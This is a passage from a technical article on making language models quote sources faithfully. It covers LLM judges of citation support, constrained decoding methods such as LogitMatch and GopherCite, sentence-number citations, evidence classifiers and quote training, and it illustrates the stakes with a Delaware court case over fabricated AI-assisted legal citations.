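| Runs with a quotation found in the abstract | 83.3 | 91.2 | 91.2 |
| Labels with a supporting quotation, according to LLM judges | 73.8–78.8 | 48.0–59.0 | 67.2–73.5 |

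Asking for a quotation made all three models abstain about two percentage points more often. It also lowered the share of correct labels, but only Claude Opus 4.5's drop was statistically significant. On the trials they labelled, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash scored slightly higher when they had to quote, which suggests that they abstained on some cases they would have got wrong. Claude Opus 4.5 scored lower even on the trials it labelled, possibly because a single sentence rarely proves that a trial admitted both groups. The models' most common error was to label such trials as metastatic only.

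The figures for valid quotations, 83.3% to 91.2%, are shares of all runs, including those in which the model abstained and quoted nothing. Of the quotations the models gave, between 96% and 99% were in the abstract, so the models rarely misquoted.

Quotations that didn't support their labels were a much bigger problem. Each of the three models also judged this support, seeing only the label and the quotation. Gemini 3 Flash had the most accurate labels but the least convincing quotations. It may have worked out the label from the whole abstract and then quoted a sentence that proves only part of the label. Its quotations also varied the most when it repeated the task.

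A filter can use the judges' verdicts to keep only labels with a supporting quotation. For Claude Opus 4.5, this raised the F1 of the labels from 0.777 to between 0.856 and 0.917, depending on the judge. For Gemini 3 Flash, the filter discarded around half of the labels, but F1 changed little, from 0.945 to between 0.932 and 0.951. Such a filter is worth using only when a model makes many errors.

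A quotation can also support a wrong label when the abstract it comes from leaves out information in the full article. The two human annotators at first disagreed on nine trials. In seven of them, the abstract mentioned only metastatic cancer, but the full article showed that patients with localised cancer could also enrol.

### How an LLM judge decides

The judge in the clinical test receives the question, one claim and its quotations. It may use the question to identify whom the claim is about, but it must treat only the quotations as evidence and ignore its own medical knowledge. It writes down its reasoning, copies the words that establish the claim, then gives a verdict and classifies any way the quotations fall short. If it can't decide between two verdicts, it must choose the less favourable one. The program collects three verdicts for each claim and takes the majority.

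To test the judge, two of the researchers labelled 70 claims without seeing its verdicts. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement that two raters would reach by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

One researcher agreed with the judge on 64 of the 70 claims, or 91.4%. Given how often each of them used each verdict, they would agree on 39.6% by chance, so kappa is (0.914 − 0.396) ÷ (1 − 0.396) = 0.86. Kappa was 0.81 between the judge and the other researcher, and 0.85 between the two researchers, so the judge agreed with them about as well as they agreed with each other. Outside clinicians might agree less, since these two helped write the definitions.

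Whenever the researchers and the judge disagreed, the judge was stricter. Both researchers accepted all 30 claims that the judge had rated as fully supported. Of the 30 it had rated as partially supported, one researcher would have upgraded four to full support and the other five. If the judge was equally strict with claude-opus-5, the model's true rate of full support would be about 45–47% instead of 37.1%. The same correction would put gpt-5.4 at about 79%, so the difference between the models would hardly shrink.

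Other researchers report similar agreement. In *Verified Misguidance* (2026), kappa between an LLM judge and the majority of three annotators ranged from 0.79 to 0.88 on five citation tasks. It was 0.82 in *LegalCiteTrust* (2026), which scores citations in Chinese legal reports separately for existence, fidelity to the source and applicability.

LLM judges can also be more lenient than people. For *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026), fifteen researchers assessed 80 claims and agreed with an LLM judge only 69% of the time on whether a claim was fully supported. In 85% of the disagreements, the judge found full support and the person did not. Excluding one system whose claims were hard to interpret raised agreement to 75%. Developers therefore need to compare a judge with people on their own material to learn whether it is stricter or more lenient.

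### Different judges, different rates

The choice of judge can change a published rate considerably. Zhang and colleagues repeated their analysis with gpt-5-mini and grok-4.3 as judges. The table shows what share of the claims with a verbatim quotation were fully supported.

| Model that wrote the answers | Judge: deepseek-v4-flash | Judge: gpt-5-mini | Judge: grok-4.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.4 | 76.9% | 76.3% | 64.1% |
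| gemini-3.8-flash | 73.5% | 67.6% | 53.6% |
| claude-opus-5 | 37.8% | 38.9% | 29.6% |

gemini-3.8-flash loses 20 points under grok-4.3, while the order of the three models stays the same. A comparison between models that faced the same judge is therefore more reliable than any single percentage.

Goo, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis*, found an even larger relative difference. They had five automatic checkers assess the same answers about scientific literature, each of which cited whole passages. The share of citations that a checker judged unsupported ranged from about 3% to about 18%. When one checker rejected a citation, another accepted it 60–80% of the time.

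Goo and colleagues attribute much of this range to strict checkers rejecting good citations. On 208 human-labelled examples, the strictest checker accepted only 25% of the claims that people considered supported. It must have rejected good citations less often in the real answers, where it rejected at most 18% of all citations. A checker's error rate on one kind of text is evidently a poor guide to its error rate on another.

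They propose using labelled examples to decide how low a score a citation needs before the program flags it. Suppose people have identified 99 unsupported citations and the checker has scored each one, with low scores for weak support. If the program flags every new citation that scores no higher than the 90th-lowest of the 99, it will catch an unsupported one with a probability of at least 90%. In general, the threshold is the *k*-th lowest of *n* scores, where α is the acceptable chance of missing an unsupported citation:

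*k* = ⌈(*n* + 1)(1 − α)⌉

The guarantee holds only if new unsupported citations resemble the labelled ones. Goo and colleagues set a threshold to catch 90% of citations to irrelevant passages from the right paper. It caught only 37% of the unsupported citations in the human-labelled set, where the passages are on topic but don't establish the claim. Most of the shortfalls in the clinical test are also of this kind, so easy examples such as irrelevant passages would be a poor basis for setting a threshold there.

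A more expensive judge may not help much. Leung, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?*, tested eight LLM judges on 624 pairs of claims and web sources, many with deliberate errors. One claim describes the Taylor series in calculus as a finite sum, while the cited textbook defines it as an infinite one. The judges' kappa against the correct labels for whether the source supports the claim ranged from 0.58 to 0.70. Their F1 scores were not statistically distinguishable, although the most expensive judge cost about 50 times as much as the cheapest. All the judges' scores may be too high, because six language models proposed the labels before a person reviewed them.

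### Is full support from the quotation alone too strict?

Quotations are meant to let a busy reader check an answer on the spot, so it makes sense to require that they establish the whole claim. The details that claims add often matter, such as when to start a drug. Accepting partial support also hides large differences between the models, since by that standard 97.7% of claude-opus-5's claims and 98.3% of gpt-5.4's were supported.

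But the strict standard penalises some claims that a reader would readily accept. In another example from the clinical test, glm-5.2 wrote that high-intensity statins can lower LDL cholesterol by at least 50%, but its quotation mentions only "high-intensity LDL-C reductions". A cardiologist knows that "high-intensity" means a reduction of at least 50%, though a patient would need the definition. The judge has to ignore such knowledge when checking the quotation.

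Some claims are also hard to prove with any short quotation. In the data from Windisch and colleagues, the label for localised cancer means that patients with metastatic cancer could not enrol. A sentence about the patients who did enrol may not show that metastatic patients were excluded, and the abstract may contain no sentence that does.

The standard is also too lenient because it ignores the text around the quotation. In the example of the 75-year-old with diabetes, the quotation about aspirin is verbatim from the invented guideline, and it fully supports the claim that aspirin lowers this patient's risk of a heart attack. But the guideline advises against aspirin in the next sentence, and a judge given only the question, the claim and the quotation can't know that. The answer would pass every check in the clinical test.

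It therefore seems best to use two checks and report both results. In the first, a judge reads only the quotation and decides how much of the claim a reader can verify from it. In the second, another judge reads the surrounding section and looks for anything that limits or contradicts the claim. The recovery test resembles the second check, but it searched only for supporting passages, so it could have missed a nearby passage that contradicted the claim. Doses, dates, negations and patient groups should have to appear in the quotation itself, but a system for specialists can have looser rules for definitions they all know.

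### When only the quotation marks disappear

A false claim can also remain after the false quotation supporting it is removed, as a Delaware court case shows. In January 2026, the defendants in *Leiske v. Kidd*, a dispute over legal fees, told the court that the other side's brief contained invented quotations and legal propositions. The plaintiffs' lawyer had used an AI tool to revise the brief and had not verified the citations before filing it. A corrected brief followed the next day.

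In *Kevin Leiske et al. v. Robert Gregory Kidd et al*, Judge Will (2026) found that the lawyer had "merely deleted quotation marks while preserving the fabricated legal synthesis". For example, the corrected brief still cited a real decision, *Perconti v. Thornton Oil Corp.*, for the idea that people who manage a company almost always share its financial interests, but that decision concerns the use of company money for personal benefit and does not contain the idea.

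The court later ordered the lawyer to pay $2,500 and did not penalise the law firm, according to Bureau of AI's *Delaware Chancery Court fined a Richards Layton & Finger attorney $2,500*, an entry in a register of AI incidents. Brinsa (2026), in *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case*, dates the decision to November 13 and says that the lawyer chaired the firm's AI subcommittee and had left citation checking to a junior lawyer and a paralegal.

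Deleting the quotation marks made the brief harder to check, because a search could have exposed the invented quotations but cannot check a paraphrase. The same judge had already found both kinds of error in a single motion in *An v. Archblock* (Delaware Court of Chancery, 2025). The motion attributed a sentence to a decision that does not contain it, and cited another real decision for a point about the exchange of evidence, which that decision never discusses. A quotation search would catch only the first error.

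Checking that a cited decision exists also doesn't show whether a model has explained the citation correctly. *From Judgments to Issues* (2026) used a language model to extract the citations from 50 court judgments and explain how the judge had used each one. Even after a filter for invented citations, annotators found only about 80% of the explanations faithful.

Software repeats the Delaware lawyer's mistake if it deletes quotations it can't find in the source but keeps the claims. The share of absent quotations then falls to zero, but the answer is no more accurate. Zhang and colleagues calculate their final rate over all of a model's claims, so a claim that has lost its quotation still counts as a failure.

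## Methods that stop a model from inventing quotations

A search can show that a quotation isn't in the source only after the model has written it, and the system must then handle a claim that has lost its evidence. Developers can also design the system to prevent such quotations. In constrained decoding, software blocks every token that would depart from the source text. In another design, the model gives the number of a source sentence and a program inserts the words. A classifier can also mark passages in the source without generating any text. Training a model to quote faithfully makes invented quotations rarer but cannot rule them out.

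### Blocking tokens that depart from the source

Constrained decoding restricts the tokens a model may produce at each step. The software gives forbidden tokens a probability of zero and picks from the rest in the usual way. Suppose a model has copied "the pharmacist has" from a patient's message. The source continues with "try", so the software blocks "tried", even if it has the highest score. The model can only write "try" or close the quotation.

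*ChopChop* (2025), which describes a general framework for such constraints, defines two properties that a constrained decoder should have. The decoder is sound if everything it produces satisfies the constraint, and complete if it can produce everything that satisfies the constraint. For quotations, soundness means that every quotation appears in the source, and completeness means that the model can quote any passage from it. A decoder that could quote only the first sentence of a document would be sound but too incomplete to be of much use.

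*Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022) describes GopherCite, an early system of this kind from DeepMind. GopherCite is a model with 280 billion parameters that answers questions using web pages from Google Search. It writes a claim, a page title and a quotation, with special marks around each part, and a program uses the marks to track which part the model is writing. The claim can contain any token, but the title must be that of a supplied page, and the quotation can contain only tokens that start, continue or end a passage from those pages.

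Menick and colleagues added the constraint because the original model, Gopher, often failed to copy longer quotations exactly, even with examples in its prompt. Training on about 5,000 good answers helped, and the model then quoted perfectly about 75% of the time without the constraint. However, the software was only a prototype, and in a later stage of training they still had to penalise the model for quotations that did not match the source.

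The constraint ensured that the quoted words were real, and Menick and colleagues also tested whether the quotations were useful. People rated answers to 121 questions from a Reddit forum for simple explanations. An answer passed if it was a reasonable reply and its quotation was enough to establish it. When Gopher wrote both the answer and a constrained quotation, 20.7% of its answers passed. When Gopher wrote only the answer and a program picked the most similar sentences from the page as evidence, 42.1% passed. The program's evidence was always two sentences longer than the answer, which may explain part of the difference. The researchers used human ratings to train GopherCite to choose its quotations, and 66.9% of the best version's answers passed.

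### LogitMatch

LogitMatch, the method by Semin and colleagues, works on answers in JSON and switches between three modes:

- *Default*: the model can write any token.
- *Select*: when the model opens the field for quoted words, it has to start with a token that occurs in the source.
- *Copy*: the model can write only what comes next in the source or a closing quotation mark, which returns it to default mode.

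In the French town example, the model writes "Saint" in select mode. The source continues with a space and a hyphen, so the software stops the model from writing a hyphen without the space. The model then answers "Saint - Gaudens", which an exact search will find.

The rule for copy mode needs care because a tokeniser can split the same text in several ways. The source text "Hello." may reach the model as the tokens "Hello" and ".", but the model may write it as "Hel", "lo" and ".". If the software accepted only the source's own tokens, it would block a correct copy. LogitMatch therefore allows any token whose characters match the text that comes next. Suppose a model is partway through a quotation and the source continues with "Hello.":

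| Text still to copy | Allowed, if the tokens exist | Blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Hello. | H, He, Hel, Hello, Hello. | Help, Hi |
| lo. (after "Hel") | l, lo, lo. | p, la |
| . (after "Hello") | . | !, ? |

The constraint also lets the model end the quotation at any of these points, even mid-word after "Hel", because the quoted text would still be verbatim.

Quotation marks cause a similar problem, because one token may contain both a mark and part of the text. For example, the token `"London` opens the field and starts the quotation, so the software has to check "London" against the source. The software also has to allow a token that contains a full stop and a closing mark if the full stop comes next in the source.

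Mistakes in such details can make a model's output much worse. *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation* (2026) found that constraints improved output or left it about as good when they allowed all valid output, but reduced correctness by up to 97% when they wrongly blocked valid output. Those tests were on code, but a decoder that rejected "Hel" would make the same kind of error. *Machine-Checked Grammar-Constrained Decoding* (2026) notes that even carefully engineered, peer-reviewed systems have had bugs that let invalid output through or blocked valid output, so it provides a computer-checked proof for the core of one algorithm. For quotations, a simpler safeguard is to search the source for the exact text of each quotation in the finished answer.

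Semin and colleagues compared LogitMatch with ordinary matching. With LogitMatch, Mistral-Small-24B's F1 rose from 15.5 to 23.0 on grammatical errors, but Llama-3.3-70B's F1 fell from 81.7 to 79.8 on names. The table shows the results when the models also had to give an occurrence number.

| Model (F1 in %) | Names, matching | Names, LogitMatch | Grammar, matching | Grammar, LogitMatch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
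| Qwen3-8B | 73.0 | 72.4 | 15.4 | 21.3 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 78.3 | 75.2 | 18.6 | 24.4 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 81.6 | 79.1 | 20.8 | 20.5 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 88.2 | 89.8 | 38.6 | 45.1 |

LogitMatch clearly helped three of the four models on the grammar task, where the texts contain mistakes that a model may correct as it copies. All four still did better on this task with tagging. On the names task, LogitMatch lowered the scores of Mistral-Small-24B and Llama-3.3-70B by two to three points, well above the variation between repeated runs.

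The constraint may lower scores on names by making a model copy the wrong text. Suppose an article mentions "NY" and "New Jersey", and a model starts to write out "NY" as "New York". It can write "New", because that word occurs in the article, but then it has to continue with "Jersey" or stop. The system therefore reports a wrong place as well as missing the right one, whereas ordinary matching would only miss the right one, because it would discard "New York" as absent from the article.

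LogitMatch also cannot tell which of several identical passages a model is quoting. On the pattern lookup, Llama-3.3-70B scored about the same with the constraint as without it. The software needs access to individual token scores, so Semin and colleagues could not use it with GPT-5-mini.

### Learning when to start and stop

A model forced to copy from the source can still begin or end a passage in the wrong place. Zhang, Gao and colleagues tested forced copying on contracts, scientific articles, code and random strings, and counted an answer as correct only if it matched the expected text exactly, including its boundaries. Three small models averaged 51.9% without a constraint and 51.6% when they could only continue with text from the source. On contracts, the constrained models scored zero because the clauses had to go inside JSON strings, where line breaks and quotation marks are written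 differently.

CopyGen adjusts the model's scores instead of blocking tokens. It first measures how much of the latest output also occurs as an unbroken sequence in the source. If the match is long enough, one small trained network determines whether to start copying and another predicts how many tokens to copy. The main model then scores the proposed tokens one by one. CopyGen adds a learned correction to each token's source margin, raising the margin where the model tends to depart from the passage and lowering it where the model tends to continue past the end. It outputs the proposed tokens up to the first one whose adjusted margin is zero or less.

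CopyGen raised the average from 51.9% to 70.3%. It also made Qwen3-8B's output about three times as fast on real documents, because the software can add many tokens in one step. But CopyGen doesn't guarantee verbatim quotations, because the model still writes freely outside copy mode. It also depends on suitable training data. Training on articles and code alone did not improve Qwen3-8B's score of 16.3% on contracts, while training on contracts raised it to 34.8%.

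### Pointing to a numbered sentence

A model can cite sentences by number instead of copying them. A program numbers the sentences before the model reads them, the model cites "[12]" or "[12-14]", and a program inserts the text of those sentences. The model only has to repeat a number printed beside the text, rather than work out a character offset. A program can reject a number that does not exist, and any valid number corresponds to real text, although the model may still cite the wrong sentence.

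Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *LongCite*, trained two small models to cite this way. They had a language model create 44,600 examples from long documents in four steps:

1. The model writes a question and an answer.
2. A program retrieves passages of 128 tokens that resemble the answer, and the model adds citations to them.
3. The model picks out the supporting sentences in each cited passage.
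4. A program discards examples with too few citations.

GPT-4o scored the citations on whether they were relevant and whether the cited text supported each statement. It gave 72.0 to LongCite-8B's citations, 65.6 to its own, and 19.7 to those of Llama-3.1-8B, a model of the same size without this training. LongCite-8B's citations averaged 85 tokens, while GPT-4o's averaged 220, or about six sentences. GPT-4o's score for correctness also fell from 78.2 to 69.4 when it had to add citations as it wrote. These models are old, and current ones may not have this problem.

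Anthropic offers a similar feature for its Claude models. According to the company's documentation, *Citations*, software divides plain text and PDFs into sentences, and the model refers to those sentences in an internal format. Other software turns these references into the cited words and their exact location, so the model doesn't have to count characters. In Anthropic's example, the document is "The grass is green. The sky is blue.", and the model's answer "green" comes with the first sentence and the character offsets 0 and 20.

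The cited words do not count as output tokens, so developers do not pay for the model to write them. For PDFs, the location is a page number, and the feature cannot cite scanned pages without extractable text. It also does not guarantee that every statement has a citation. If a prompt asks for JSON only, the answer may contain few or no citations, so Anthropic advises developers to check that each extracted value has at least one.

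According to Anthropic's guide to the feature, the smallest passage the model can cite from plain text is a whole sentence. A sentence in a contract may run to 100 words and cover rent, notice and interest, so a reader checking the interest rate has to search for it. Hirsch, Slobodkin and colleagues (2025) argue in *LAQuer* that citations for whole sentences give readers too much to check, because most sentences contain several facts. Their system lets a reader highlight a few words in an answer and then looks for the matching words in the source.

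Hirsch and colleagues tried two ways to find those words. In the first, a language model writes out the source passage, so it could again miscopy the text. If the passage it writes is not in the source, a program searches for an approximate match, then asks the model up to five more times. If those attempts fail, the program shows the original, longer citation. The second method compares the lists of numbers that represent words inside the model, which requires access to the model's weights.

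Developers can also divide the text into smaller units. Anthropic lets them supply their own blocks, such as the numbered items of a contract clause, and does not divide these further. But a unit smaller than a sentence can leave out words that change the meaning. If the unit is the whole sentence "Patients with ulcers should not take aspirin daily", a model cannot cite "take aspirin daily" without "should not". For medical and legal texts, this protection is probably worth the extra reading, though it does not help when the exception is in the next sentence.

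### Marking passages without writing them

A token classifier takes a question and a passage and gives each token a probability of being evidence. A program then groups runs of likely tokens into spans and copies those spans from the source text. The classifier generates no text, so it cannot misquote the source, but it can select text that isn't evidence.

*ACL-Verbatim* by Recski and colleagues uses this method to answer questions with text from more than 100,000 research papers. It builds on VerbatimRAG, an open-source framework that retrieves passages, extracts the relevant words and places them in an answer. To train the classifier, which has 150 million parameters, Recski and colleagues had a much larger model, Qwen 3.6 35B, mark evidence in about 21,000 question–passage pairs. The classifier tends to mark many small fragments around the real evidence, so a program drops marked spans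 of fewer than ten characters and joins spans that are at most 20 characters apart.

The classifier reached a word-level F1 of 53.6. GLM-5, the best language model in the test, scored 48.7, and the model that produced the classifier's training data scored 46.7. The classifier marks less text than the language models, but a larger share of what it marks is correct. Its precision was 65.4% and its recall 45.4%, compared with 44.5% and 53.8% for GLM-5.

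This caution suits the test, in which 53 of the 100 passages contained nothing relevant. The classifier marked nothing in 60 passages, while Mistral Small marked nothing in only 35 when its prompt encouraged broad selection. The classifier's lead might shrink or disappear on a test with only relevant passages. A version trained on several subject areas scored 46.3, below GLM-5, so some of the advantage probably comes from training on the same kind of papers as those in the test. The classifier is still practical for an organisation that cannot send documents to an outside company, because it takes about half a second per passage on an ordinary processor.

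A VerbatimRAG system can instead check quotations after a language model has written them. KR Labs' *Verbatim Core (Extractor)*, a guide to part of the framework, describes an option in which the model writes out the passages and a program verifies that they exist in the source.

VerbatimRAG puts the extracted passages into a template. A fixed template can contain only a heading and the quotations, so it adds no claim that could go beyond the evidence. A language model can also write a template for each question, with gaps for the passages. The answer then reads better, but the model might write "The treatment worked well:" before a genuine quotation that reports a weak effect.

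### Training a model to quote

Training can make a model more likely to quote accurately. Zhang, Marone and colleagues (2024), in *Verifiable by Design*, trained models to quote Wikipedia from memory, using a method named Quote-Tuning. They sampled several answers to each question and scored each by the share of its 25-character sequences that occur in Wikipedia:

score = sequences found in Wikipedia ÷ all 25-character sequences in the answer

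They then paired a high-scoring answer with a lower-scoring one of similar length and trained the model to prefer the first. The average score of Llama-2-7B-chat's answers rose from 34.9% to 54.5%. In one example, before this training, the model wrote that LeBron James had won the most NBA Most Valuable Player awards. Afterward, it correctly named Kareem Abdul-Jabbar and used much of Wikipedia's wording.

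After Quote-Tuning, nearly half of the sequences in an average answer were still not in Wikipedia, and the answers don't mark which words are quotations. Fragments from different articles also count toward the score. Quote-Tuning is therefore mainly of historical interest for systems that quote from a supplied document.

Zhang, Gao and colleagues trained models on examples of the exact text to copy. This raised the average share of exact answers from 51.9% to 91.3%, a much larger gain than CopyGen alone produced. On contracts, the share rose from 13.7% to 95.0%, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a much larger model without this training, reached only 56.0%. Much of the gain from training probably came from learning the format the test required and where answers should start and end.

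Adding CopyGen to the trained models raised the average to 95.2%, but more than 90% of that gain came from random strings. On contracts and scientific articles, it added only about 0.2 percentage points. Training a small model on examples would therefore help most when it has to quote from a known kind of document. Even with both methods, about one answer in twenty was wrong, so the quotations still need to be checked.

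### Preventing errors or checking for them

Prompting the model to quote exactly and then searching the source for each quotation may now be enough for the best models. Most models in the clinical test by Zhang, Chen and colleagues quoted reliably with no special decoding or training. A search works with any model, takes very little compute and needs no access to token scores. If a system shows only quotations that pass an exact search, readers can be as sure that the words appear in the source as they would be with constrained decoding.

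The case for prevention is stronger for small models, because so many of their quotations fail the check. In the clinical test, 31% of claude-haiku-4.5's quotations failed. At that rate, a project with a million quotations would have 310,000 failures. If every new attempt had the same chance of success, about 30,000 would remain after two retries. The real number would probably be higher, because the same awkward passages tend to fail each time. Rejecting these quotations would leave gaps, and reviewing them by hand would take too long.

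Scale alone is a weak argument for prevention when a model already copies well. A model that misquotes once in 1,000 times will make about 1,000 errors in a million quotations, but the search finds these, and a project of that size can usually discard or redo 0.1% of its output.

Preventing invented quotations can also hide a useful warning. When Kim's shortened articles led the model to invent evidence, searching the text for the quotations exposed the problem. With constrained decoding, the model would have had to quote a genuine but irrelevant passage from the remaining text, and the search would have accepted it. A system that uses constrained decoding therefore needs to let the model return no quotation, and to check separately whether a quotation supports the claim.

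| Method | Access needed | Main cost | Can the model misquote? | Likely remaining problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt and search | Any model | Retries and rejected answers | Yes, but the search finds it | Claims without evidence |
| Constrained decoding | Token scores | Complex software | No, if the software is correct | Real words from the wrong passage |
| Sentence or block numbers | Any model | Slightly longer input | No | Wrong sentence or too much text |
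| Token classifier | A small model trained for the task | Training data | No | Missed or badly cut passages |
| Training to quote | The model's weights or a training service | Training data and computing time | Yes | Occasional copying errors |

Sentence numbers seem the best starting point for most new systems. They work with any model, use fewer output tokens and avoid cutting a "not" out of a sentence. Prompting a model for a quotation and then searching for it in the source suits strong models when a reader needs a short phrase. Constrained decoding suits an organisation that runs its own small model and needs passages shorter than a sentence, and a classifier suits one that only wants to highlight evidence. None of these studies tested all the methods on the same documents, so a direct comparison could change these choices.

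None of the methods ensures that a model picks the right passage, so a model can still cite the clause on rent increases to answer a question about termination. The source itself may also be unsuitable. Menick and colleagues tested GopherCite on questions that invite common misconceptions and found that training it to support its answers with quotations had not made the answers more truthful. They point out that a quotation can support an answer even when it comes from a text about a fictional world.
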